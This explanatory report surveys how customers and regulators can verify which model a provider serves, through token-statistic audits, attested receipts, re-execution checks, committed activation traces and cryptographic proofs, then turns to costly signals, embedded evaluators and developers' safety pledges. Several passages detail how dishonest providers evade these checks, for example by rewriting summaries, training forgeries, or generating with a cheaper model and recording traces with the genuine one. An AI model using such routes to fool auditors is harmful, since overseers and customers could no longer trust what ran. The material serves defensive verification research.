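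For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary. It then trains an adapter, a small addition to the weights that makes the model use the chosen words more often in its summaries. Once the service is running, the auditor sees only the claimed model name and the summary. It counts the chosen tokens in the summary, C, and calculates

Z = (C − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. A score below the threshold suggests that another model wrote the summary.

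The auditor doesn't need the provider's logs or access to its servers during the audit. But it needs trusted copies of the models beforehand, and the provider has to run the adapter without being able to copy it or learn the key. The method suits a regulator or large customer that can insist on cooperation, but is no use to someone who bought access from an anonymous reseller.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method detected 99.9% of substituted summaries for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%.

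The 1% false-alarm rate applies when the provider serves the model at 16-bit precision. For three of the four models, the test also flagged 92 to 99.9% of summaries from 8-bit copies, even though the method counts these as the same model. Part of this sensitivity may come from an optional step in training the adapter, which an auditor who doesn't care about precision could leave out. For the smallest model, the test flagged only 4 to 45% of 8-bit summaries, so it isn't a reliable test of precision either.

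Dishonest providers can also evade the test. Rewriting the summaries with a bilingual method lowered the detection rate to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A provider could also train a substitute to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 63% of these forgeries. The simplest trick is to have the claimed model write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect this unless something else links the summary to the answer.

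### What a failed test can justify

*API-TAIL* achieved a 69% detection rate in one of its harder settings. Suppose a test with that detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate is run on 1,000 services, 100 of which secretly use a different model for a tenth of their answers. It would flag 69 of the dishonest services and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so about two in five of the flagged services would be honest.

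Repeating the test with fresh prompts removes many false alarms caused by chance. It doesn't help an honest provider with unusual settings, which will keep failing for the same reason. One provider that openly documents adding its own system prompt failed 79% of Mei and colleagues' audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

After a failed test, a customer can reasonably ask the provider for its numerical precision, sampling settings and system prompt, then repeat the test against a trusted copy configured the same way. If the service still fails, the customer has good grounds to demand stronger evidence, such as an attestation of which weights the server loaded. Seizing the provider's stake on the test alone would be much harder to justify, because an honest provider could lose its money over a formatting error.

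A penalty could be fair if the contract fixed every relevant setting, because a large and repeated difference would then be a breach whatever the cause. But providers often don't disclose those settings. Gao and colleagues tested nine companies, only two of which had disclosed optimizations that change a model's output.

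## Tying answers to committed weights

A cooperating provider can offer much stronger evidence than its text alone by tying each answer to a specific set of weights. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example receives a summary of a patient's record and wants to be able to prove which model wrote it, perhaps months later in a dispute.

### From the weights to the answer

Before the service opens, the developer commits to the model by publishing a hash of its weights. The commitment should also cover the tokenizer (the component that converts text into tokens) and the configuration files, since a change to either can change the answers. The service then shows that it loaded files with the same hashes. Along with the summary, the hospital gets a receipt that links its request, the committed weights and the text of the answer, and the hospital can check this link.

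Each link is necessary. Without the published commitment, nobody could identify the weights a receipt refers to, so the provider could issue valid receipts for a small model, replace that model the following week, and keep the same name throughout. Without evidence of loading, the server may be running different weights from those the published hash identifies. Without the receipt, a provider could load the right model on one server to show anyone who asks, and answer the hospital from a cheaper model on another.

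The receipt has to cover the request as well as the answer. Otherwise the provider could add a hidden instruction to the request, such as one to recommend a certain drug. The committed weights would still have produced the answer, but to a different request from the one the user sent.

Researchers have tried four ways of tying answers to committed weights: using attested hardware, rerunning the model, committing to a trace of the model's internal activity, and proving the computation cryptographically.

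### Attested loading

A TEE's launch measurement usually doesn't cover the weights, so software inside the protected machine has to hash them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The software hashes the request, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer, and adds these hashes to the signed Intel report, together with the verifier's fresh random number and the GPU's own attestation. The hospital can check its request and the summary against their hashes, and compare the weights' hash with the published one, without seeing the weights. In a longer conversation, the receipt also covers the earlier questions and answers, because they are part of the model's input.

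Issuing a receipt for a single answer is slow. Llama-3.1-8B took 43.3 seconds to answer one question with a receipt and 14.5 seconds without one. Hashing, mostly of the 15 GB of weights, took about 27 of the extra seconds. A session of 50 questions needed hardly more hashing than a single question, so it took 256 seconds instead of 227, or about 0.6 seconds more per question. For Phi-4-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the session took 249 seconds instead of 233.

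The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's weights once, at start-up, though its purpose is to log every piece of user data that leaves the protected machine. The server's software package includes the expected hashes of the model's files. A loader hashes the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration, and the serving program can load the model only if all the hashes match. Because the attestation covers the whole package, anyone who checks the attestation and has read the loader's code knows which weights the server must have loaded. Shiina and colleagues ran the system with Qwen3-32B on an H100.

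In this design, the hospital uses an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine, so it knows that any answer arriving over the connection came from that machine. The hospital would have a harder time convincing a court, because it could have written the answer itself. A PAL\*M receipt is more useful in a dispute because the hospital can give it to anyone who knows how to check Intel's signature.

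Both systems depend on secure hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues used the program Tamarin to check their protocol for security flaws, but they assumed that nobody taps the memory or swaps the GPU. A provider that can forge attestations, as researchers did in 2025, can forge these receipts too.

Loading the right weights doesn't guarantee the right answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in responses to English prompts. A hash of the weights would not have revealed this, because the fault was in how the service chose tokens.

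### Running the answer again

A verifier with its own copy of the weights can detect such faults without trusting the provider's hardware, by running the same request and comparing the results. But two honest runs can give different answers.

As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the serving software, the number of chips sharing the work, and how many other customers' requests the server is handling at the time.

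Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token.

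One solution is to fix the order of the arithmetic. Special routines make each result independent of the other requests on the server, so the same model, software and type of chip give identical results. The verifier then only has to check that its answer is identical to the provider's. Shiina and colleagues used such a setting, with the temperature at zero, when they compared their system with a simpler version, and the final answers matched in all 723 pairs of tasks. This approach fails if the verifier has a different type of chip or the provider uses its own faster routines.

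#### Tolerances for internal values

The alternative is to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, along with their positions, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

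The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. It counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, and compares the remaining digits. For 16-bit models, a record fails if more than 38 exponents differ. The results fell well below or well above this limit.

| Comparison | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
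| Same model, different GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model, different software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| Same model with an added system prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The check is fast because the verifier already has the text, and a model can read a finished text in a single pass, though it must write one token at a time. With Llama-2-13B, the provider took 0.26 milliseconds per token to make the record, and the verifier took 81 milliseconds to validate it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the method in use on a model trained partly on untrusted computers. Validators can check answers up to 100 times faster than those computers generate them. They examine a random sample, reward valid batches and penalize invalid ones. Karvonen and colleagues put the general advantage lower, with reading at 3 to 5 times the throughput of writing.

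A dishonest provider could also exploit this difference in speed by having a small model write the hospital's summary and then having the named model read the text once to produce the record. The record would pass the check because the named model did process that text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, so the method may distinguish the two reliably only when both sides use the same chips and software.

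#### Checking the choice of each token

Karvonen and colleagues address the problem of a substitute writer by checking how the provider chose each token. The random numbers behind these choices come from a starting value, the seed, and the provider and verifier can agree on one. Serving programs such as vLLM then choose the token i with the highest total

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. The verifier calculates the same totals with its own copy of the model. The deviation is the highest total minus the total for the provider's token, so it is zero if the provider's token has the highest total.

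Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.20 for "stable" and 14.19 for "steady", and the provider returned "steady". Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01. If the total for "steady" were 11, rounding would be a very unlikely explanation. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average for servers known to be honest.

Honest servers chose the same token as the verifier more than 98% of the time. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens, or roughly one long paragraph, could be enough to separate a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and a customer using an open model can apply it without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers. Cai and colleagues' word-for-word comparison failed at that setting because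 it did not allow for rounding differences.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. For one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a provider was storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits. For the largest model, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the accepted servers included two types of GPU, but another way of combining the deviations could.

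One legitimate program, from Hugging Face, differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit working memory did, and the researchers left it out of the accepted group for their main results. A verifier must also decide which differences to tolerate, and it may reject a provider that has done nothing dishonest.

Re-execution also requires the verifier to have the weights, the request and the answer. This is easy with an open model and a prompt that contains nothing private. With a closed model, the developer would have to hand over its weights or let the verifier use them in a guarded cluster, like those proposed for checking training. In the hospital's case, the verifier would also see the patient's record.

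### Committed traces of internal activity

A provider can show a verifier some of the model's internal values without sharing the weights. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the verifier requested these values only after the model had answered. A dishonest provider could therefore send the verifier's questions to the genuine model and everyone else's to a substitute.

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal features before it knows what the verifier will ask for. The scheme uses a sparse autoencoder, which translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. At each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features in one agreed layer. It then combines the records in a Merkle tree by hashing each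 record, then repeatedly hashing groups of hashes together until one remains. The provider publishes this final hash with the answer. It can later reveal any one record and show that the record belongs to the tree, but it can't change a record without changing the published hash.

The verifier then chooses some positions at random. The provider reveals the features recorded there, and the verifier compares them with reference values that the genuine model produced on 96 known prompts. A large enough difference suggests that another model was running.

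Liu tested 17 disguised or substituted models against three genuine ones with 1.7, 2 and 9 billion parameters. The scheme rejected all 17, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the genuine model's features. It added 224 bytes per request. Making the commitment added 18.5% to the processing time when the server handled one request at a time, and at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because on the smallest model Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, and new honest servers could score higher.

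As Liu points out, the commitment doesn't prove that the recorded features came from the computation that produced the answer. A provider could answer with a model that uses less compute while running the genuine one alongside it to make the trace. On Liu's equipment, this took 97% as long as honest service, so there was little to gain. The saving might be greater in other setups because, as with TOPLOC, the genuine model would only have to process the finished text, which takes less compute than generating it.

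The scheme reveals less than re-execution does, but it needs a sparse autoencoder for the model and a public set of reference values. A developer of a closed model would have to publish both, which would give outsiders some information about how the model works.

### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs are the only method here that gives an exact guarantee without relying on special hardware or revealing the weights. The provider turns the model's whole calculation into equations and proves that the answer satisfies them all for the committed weights.

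This takes a great deal of computation because every elementary step requires its own cryptographic work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, estimate that generating such proofs adds 1,000 times the original computation or more. Ong and colleagues add that translating a model into equations lowers the quality of its answers and prevents the provider from using fast serving programs.

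The usual example is zkLLM, a system from 2024 tested on Llama-2-13B. Ong and colleagues report that it takes 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it, but Karvonen and colleagues read the first figure as the time to commit to the weights and the second as the time to produce the proof. Either way, proving one pass through the model takes about a quarter of an hour. If every token needed a separate proof, a 2,000-token answer would take 18 to 23 days to prove. A provider could return its answers immediately and later prove only a few that an auditor picked at random, but even that would be slow.

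Anchuri and colleagues make proving much cheaper by checking only a few random parts of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the values from neurons in the layer before, multiplied by the weights on its connections, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

The provider records the value of every neuron and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the provider reveals its value and the values that fed into it. The verifier uses the committed weights to check that the neuron's value follows from those inputs. It then picks one of the neurons that fed into that neuron and repeats the check, working back to the input. The provider can't change the input because the verifier already knows it.

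Anchuri and colleagues found that checking neurons at random throughout the network often misses a false answer, because the discrepancies tend to appear only in the later layers. Checking neurons along a path from the output to the input always includes those layers.

The method reportedly cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though its proofs are somewhat larger. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama-2-7B, it never missed a substitution between models that behaved very differently. Several attempts to forge the record also failed, including trying to adjust it step by step until it passed the checks. These results are experimental, and a better forgery method might still succeed.

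The guarantee covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially from the genuine model's, so it doesn't cover an 8-bit copy that gives almost the same answers. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the provider reveals some of the model's internal values at each check. A developer of a closed model might worry about how much a verifier could infer from these values over many audits.

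Another version uses two competing servers and works only if at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the verifier uses binary search to find the first step where their calculations diverge, then checks that step. For a calculation with a billion steps, the search takes about 30 rounds. Honest servers would need to round every result the same way, or the search could end at a harmless difference.

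### Comparing the methods

The costs in the table come from different models and machines, so they show rough scale more than exact ranking.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Measured cost | Hidden from the verifier | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M receipt | Intel, NVIDIA, the attested software, and no physical tampering | About 0.6 s per answer in a 50-question session (8 billion parameters) | The weights | The hashed weights produced this answer to this request |
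| File check at start-up | The processor and GPU makers, the attested software, and no physical tampering | One check before service begins (used with 32 billion parameters) | The weights | The server loaded the expected files |
| TOPLOC | Its own copy of the model and the tolerance | 0.26 ms per token to record and 81 ms to validate (13 billion) | Nothing | The text and recorded values fit the model, though another model may have written the text |
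| DiFR's token test | Its own copy of the model and the tolerance | Nothing for the provider; 300 or more tokens to catch a 4-bit copy (8 to 30 billion) | Nothing | The model would have chosen nearly the same tokens |
| Committed trace | The reference values | At most 2.1% more time with 32 requests together (study used 1.7 to 9 billion) | The weights and most of the trace | The recorded features resemble the genuine model's |
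| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | About 15 minutes per pass (13 billion) | The weights | The committed weights give exactly this answer |
| Sampled paths | The cryptography, and the experiments on forgery | Milliseconds (largest model tested: 7 billion) | Most of the weights and internal values | A very different model probably did not produce the answer |

For an open model, DiFR's token test is the most practical choice because it checks the chosen words directly and adds no work for the provider. The hospital has a closed model and confidential records, so attested receipts would probably suit it best, provided someone other than the provider guards the hardware. Full proofs would be even better if they were thousands of times faster.

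### Which model the hash belongs to

None of the four approaches can show by itself that the committed model is the one advertised. A provider can commit to a mediocre model from the beginning and advertise it under the name of a better one. If it then loads the committed files and issues accurate receipts, every check passes. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a zero-knowledge proof ties an answer to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. The same is true of a receipt from a TEE. Re-execution and committed traces depend on a reference copy or reference values, and someone has to establish that these belong to the advertised model.

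With an open model, anyone can download the developer's official files, hash them and compare the result with the provider's commitment. For a closed model, the best remedy is for an independent evaluator to test the model and sign a statement that includes a hash of its weights. The hospital then compares that hash with the one on its receipt. If the two match, the model that passed the tests also produced the summary.

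PAL\*M can produce the evidence for such a statement without showing the weights to the evaluator. The protected machine runs the tests and signs a report with the score and the hashes of the weights, the tokenizer and the test questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, this took 7.9 minutes, compared with 7.7 without PAL\*M. The evaluator should choose the questions, since a provider could pick ones that its model answers well.

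If the provider compresses the weights to 8 bits, the hashes no longer match, however similar the answers remain. PAL\*M can also attest that one set of weights is a compressed version of another, so the hospital could trace its receipt from the compressed weights back to the originals the evaluator tested. Producing this extra evidence increased the time to compress Llama-3.1-8B from 774 seconds to 813. Compression can still change a model's behaviour, so it would be safer to test the version the provider serves, with the system prompt it uses.

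A related proposal would have developers publish a hash for every deployed snapshot as part of the model's identifier. Software developers already publish a hash for each component of an operating system so that anyone can confirm that two copies are the same.

Under this proposal, the developer would also run its published safety tests inside a TEE and keep complete transcripts, with hashes of the inputs. It would deposit a copy of the deployed model and commit to conditions for releasing it, such as when public models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then hash the released copy and check it against the transcripts. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

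Publishing the hashes would be quick, since hashing a 15 GB model takes about half a minute. Providers might object that publishing them reveals how often they change their models. A service that runs differently compressed copies on different chips would also have to publish several hashes under one name, and customers would need to know which of them an evaluator had tested. The delayed release is less useful to the hospital, because it might come years after the dispute over the summary. Until then, the hospital would depend on the evaluator's signature.

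## Deciding whether a costly act is evidence

When a developer cannot or will not supply receipts or proofs, a verifier may have to rely on costly signals, such as a willingness to admit inspectors. A dishonest developer has a strong incentive to copy behaviour that earns trust, so the verifier has to work out whether such a developer would lose more than it gained by copying the signal.

### When an act separates honest developers from cheats

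An act separates the two only if

cost to an honest developer < value of being believed < cost to a dishonest developer

Honest and dishonest developers both have a reason to perform the act if being believed is worth more than the act costs a dishonest developer, and neither does if being believed is worth less than it costs an honest one.

Suppose a developer claims that it runs no undeclared training. Opening its data centres to inspectors would cost $5 million in staff time and security, and the resulting trust would bring in $20 million. An honest developer comes out $15 million ahead. A cheat would pay the same $5 million and also face a 50% chance that the inspectors find its hidden run, which would cost it $100 million in penalties and lost customers. Its expected cost is

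$5m + 0.5 × $100m = $55m

This is well above $20 million, so the cheating developer keeps the inspectors out. Any chance of discovery above 15% would deter it from inviting them. But the inspectors must also avoid wrongly accusing honest developers. If they did so 15% of the time, an honest developer's expected cost would rise to $20 million too, and it would have no reason to invite them. A proof of effort relies on the same difference in cost.

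Now suppose the developer gives $5 million to charity instead. The gift costs an honest developer and a cheat the same amount, and both would gain the same $20 million if it won people's trust, so both donate. If winning that trust required a $25 million gift, neither would donate. Since both make the same choice whatever the size of the donation, the verifier learns nothing about compute from the gift.

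Both examples assume that trust is worth the same to everyone. A cheat may value it more, because trust also protects the hidden run. If trust were worth $60 million to the cheat, it would let inspectors in despite the expected cost of $55 million and hope they missed the run.

In practice, some cheats will be better at hiding things than others, and some honest developers will refuse inspection to protect their weights. A developer's decision to admit inspectors or refuse them therefore changes the probability that it is cheating but doesn't prove it either way. Suppose one developer in five cheats, and 90% of honest developers and 30% of cheats admit inspectors. Cheats then make up about 8% of the developers that admit inspectors and 64% of those that refuse. If worries about theft lead half of the honest developers to refuse, the figures become 13% and 26%, so a refusal is only weak evidence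 of cheating.

### Four kinds of cost

Most research on costly signals between states builds on a 1997 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. He distinguished *sinking costs*, where a state spends something it can't recover whatever happens next, from *tying hands*, where it incurs a cost only if it later backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

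| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Possible use by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | Promising publicly to serve only the weights behind a published hash |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Building a facility where others can test its models or re-run its work |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a series | None | Paying every year for accounts of what its chips do |
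| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost | Fitting monitoring hardware that later makes honest audits cheaper |

A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test models. A promise to serve certain weights also fits this category, but it is credible only if customers can detect a substitute, because otherwise the provider risks nothing by making it.

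CSET's examples of sunk costs include testing facilities. A testing facility would cost a dishonest developer as much as an honest one, so building one is not by itself evidence of honesty. The facility becomes informative once verifiers use it to re-run work they have chosen.

CSET gives accounting tools for chips in data centres as one example of installment costs. The annual bill is the same for everyone, but the tools give the verifier repeated chances to detect a hidden run. If a run had a 5% chance of discovery each month, the chance over a year would be about 46%. But a developer can stop paying, and Quek points out that installments the sender can cancel may need another mechanism, such as tying hands, to be believable.

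CSET suggests investment in more interpretable AI models as an example of a reducible cost. Monitoring hardware could be another if it made later audits cheaper for an honest developer, while a dishonest developer's hidden work kept producing discrepancies. A forfeitable stake is also a reducible cost, since its owner gets it back if the claim holds.

Many real acts combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, a state builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Construction is a sunk cost, and maintenance is an installment cost. Opening a data centre to inspectors likewise combines a guaranteed expense with a possible later loss, and in the worked example only the possible loss separates cheats from honest developers.

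### What people find convincing

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They all read about a Country X that threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each person saw one mechanism and one cost, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible version, X had already paid the cost and would get the full amount back if it carried out the threat. People rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

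| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs and tying hands, a high cost made the threat more credible than no cost, but a low cost did not. Installment costs had a weaker effect, and the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. If the same pattern held for AI developers, a low-cost signal might earn no more trust than a bare statement.

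The rows are hard to compare because the wording alone affected the scores. At a cost of zero, all four descriptions amount to the same empty threat, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. The participants were also judging threats between imaginary countries, and a regulator reading a developer's promise of good behaviour might react differently.

Quek measured people's beliefs, which can be wrong. High sunk costs raised credibility by 0.85 points, perhaps because people assumed that only a determined country would spend so much. That assumption would mislead them about a donation that a cheat could afford just as easily. In Quek's earlier games, people made the opposite mistake. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without it.

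### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow development verifiable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would publish without editorial control, and that Anthropic could remove sensitive details but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

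At first this was only a promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question in public without revealing the hidden text.

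If Anthropic broke this arrangement by shutting METR out or suppressing a finding, METR would know at once and could say so. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, so it has no fees to lose by speaking out. If it did speak out, Anthropic would lose some of its reputation for caution, which has practical value in recruiting. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices.

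The arrangement comes fairly close to meeting the condition for claims about safety practices, because the presence of six informed outsiders would be much more awkward for a company that ignored its own rules than for one that followed them. It is weaker evidence for claims about compute. METR's staff might well notice a large undeclared training run, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. METR might therefore learn how much compute a model took but not be free to publish the figure.

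Other evaluators, in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An evaluator that could lose a contract is less likely to report a breach, so a company can expect to lose less by committing one.

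Negotiations suggest that developers are reluctant to grant evaluators the right to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, after both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. An honest developer with trade secrets would also want some control, so the bargaining isn't evidence of bad faith. But a developer gives up more by granting the right to publish than by providing desks, so a verifier should give more weight to granting that right.

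OpenAI's pledge was less definite. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. In mid-October it had not presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI said that month that it was finalizing contracts and would give details within weeks. Without a date or published terms, outsiders can't easily tell a broken promise from a delayed one, so the company loses little by delaying.

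OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

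### The White House accord and the dropped pause

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The companies agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

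The signatures reveal little about any one of these companies, because all six signed. Breaking a voluntary accord brings no legal penalty, so a signatory risks mainly bad publicity. People would eventually notice if a company appointed no auditor, but they might not notice if it appointed a friendly one and showed it very little. Even a capable auditor may struggle, because test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, researchers told NPR.

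Seven companies had made a similar set of voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found more testing for flaws and more watermarking of AI-generated content. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, said it wasn't clear whether they would have taken these steps anyway. If they would have, the commitments required nothing extra of them.

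Anthropic has also shown how a developer can withdraw a pledge. Semafor reported that in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Outsiders could detect the change because it was public, but Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy and evidently judged that the criticism would hurt it less than keeping the promise.

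The original pledge was easier to abandon because it was in a document that was expected to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended companies' early safety commitments as first attempts, often vague and explicitly preliminary, that the companies should keep revising. Revising a policy is a sensible way to improve it in a new field, but it makes the policy a weak signal. If everyone expects revisions, a company loses little by removing the part that would have constrained it.

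In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot tell when a company has come to believe this, so they could not catch it breaking the promise. A pledge to stop after a named evaluator reported a specified test result would be much easier to check.

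### Claims that nobody can prove

A verifier has little except signals for judging some claims, such as what a developer intends to do next year. A hash can identify the weights the developer serves today, but neither a hash nor a hardware report can reveal its plans. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that full verifiability may sometimes be too high a bar. He wants developers and states to produce good evidence that they pose no significant danger to others, including evidence that their statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. Otherwise, he expects each side to cut corners on safety for fear that its rivals are doing the same.

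One of Brundage's proposals is to pay whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example by revealing a secret data centre or a laboratory that shows auditors the wrong model. These rewards could turn an empty declaration into a useful signal. Suppose a developer can sign a statement that it has no undeclared training runs. Signing is worth $20 million and costs an honest developer nothing, but a liar who is exposed loses $100 million. If a liar has a 10% chance of exposure, its expected cost is $10 million, so it signs. If rewards add an independent 20% chance, the total chance rises to 28% and the expected cost to $28 million, which is more than the liar gains by signing. Brundage warns that such a scheme must not encourage people to leak dangerous technology or to create the wrongdoing they report.

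*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a much harder case: how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first. Sunk and installment costs fail here because an aggressive government, like the cheat that values trust at $60 million, has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one does. It would accept any cost that a restrained government would accept, wait until it had the lead, and then use it against its rivals.

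Tying hands also has limits in this case. A country that dominated all others might no longer care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and recover only by honouring its commitment. Even then, breaking the commitment could be worth more than any sum the United States was willing to put at risk.

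They identify two further problems that also apply to companies. A penalty that seems large to an AI's owner today may seem trivial once AI has made that owner much richer, so a signal can become weaker evidence over time. Intentions can also change when new people take charge or when the same people gain more power. A developer's past restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how it will act with a future model that is worth far more to it.

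Signals can still help when a rival is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible or whether the United States would abuse one. Reassurance then only has to make a first strike look like a bad idea. Patell and Guest suggest combining several imperfect measures. I expect this to work best when the measures have different weaknesses, since promises that all depend on reputation would fail together.

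### How signals mislead

Observers may read a signal in ways that its sender did not intend. CSET warns that companies and governments may have different ideas of what counts as costly, and that public and private messages can contradict each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people saw Amodei's September proposal as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. If the intended audience sees a concession as a manoeuvre, the developer gives something up without gaining trust, and the next developer has less reason to try.

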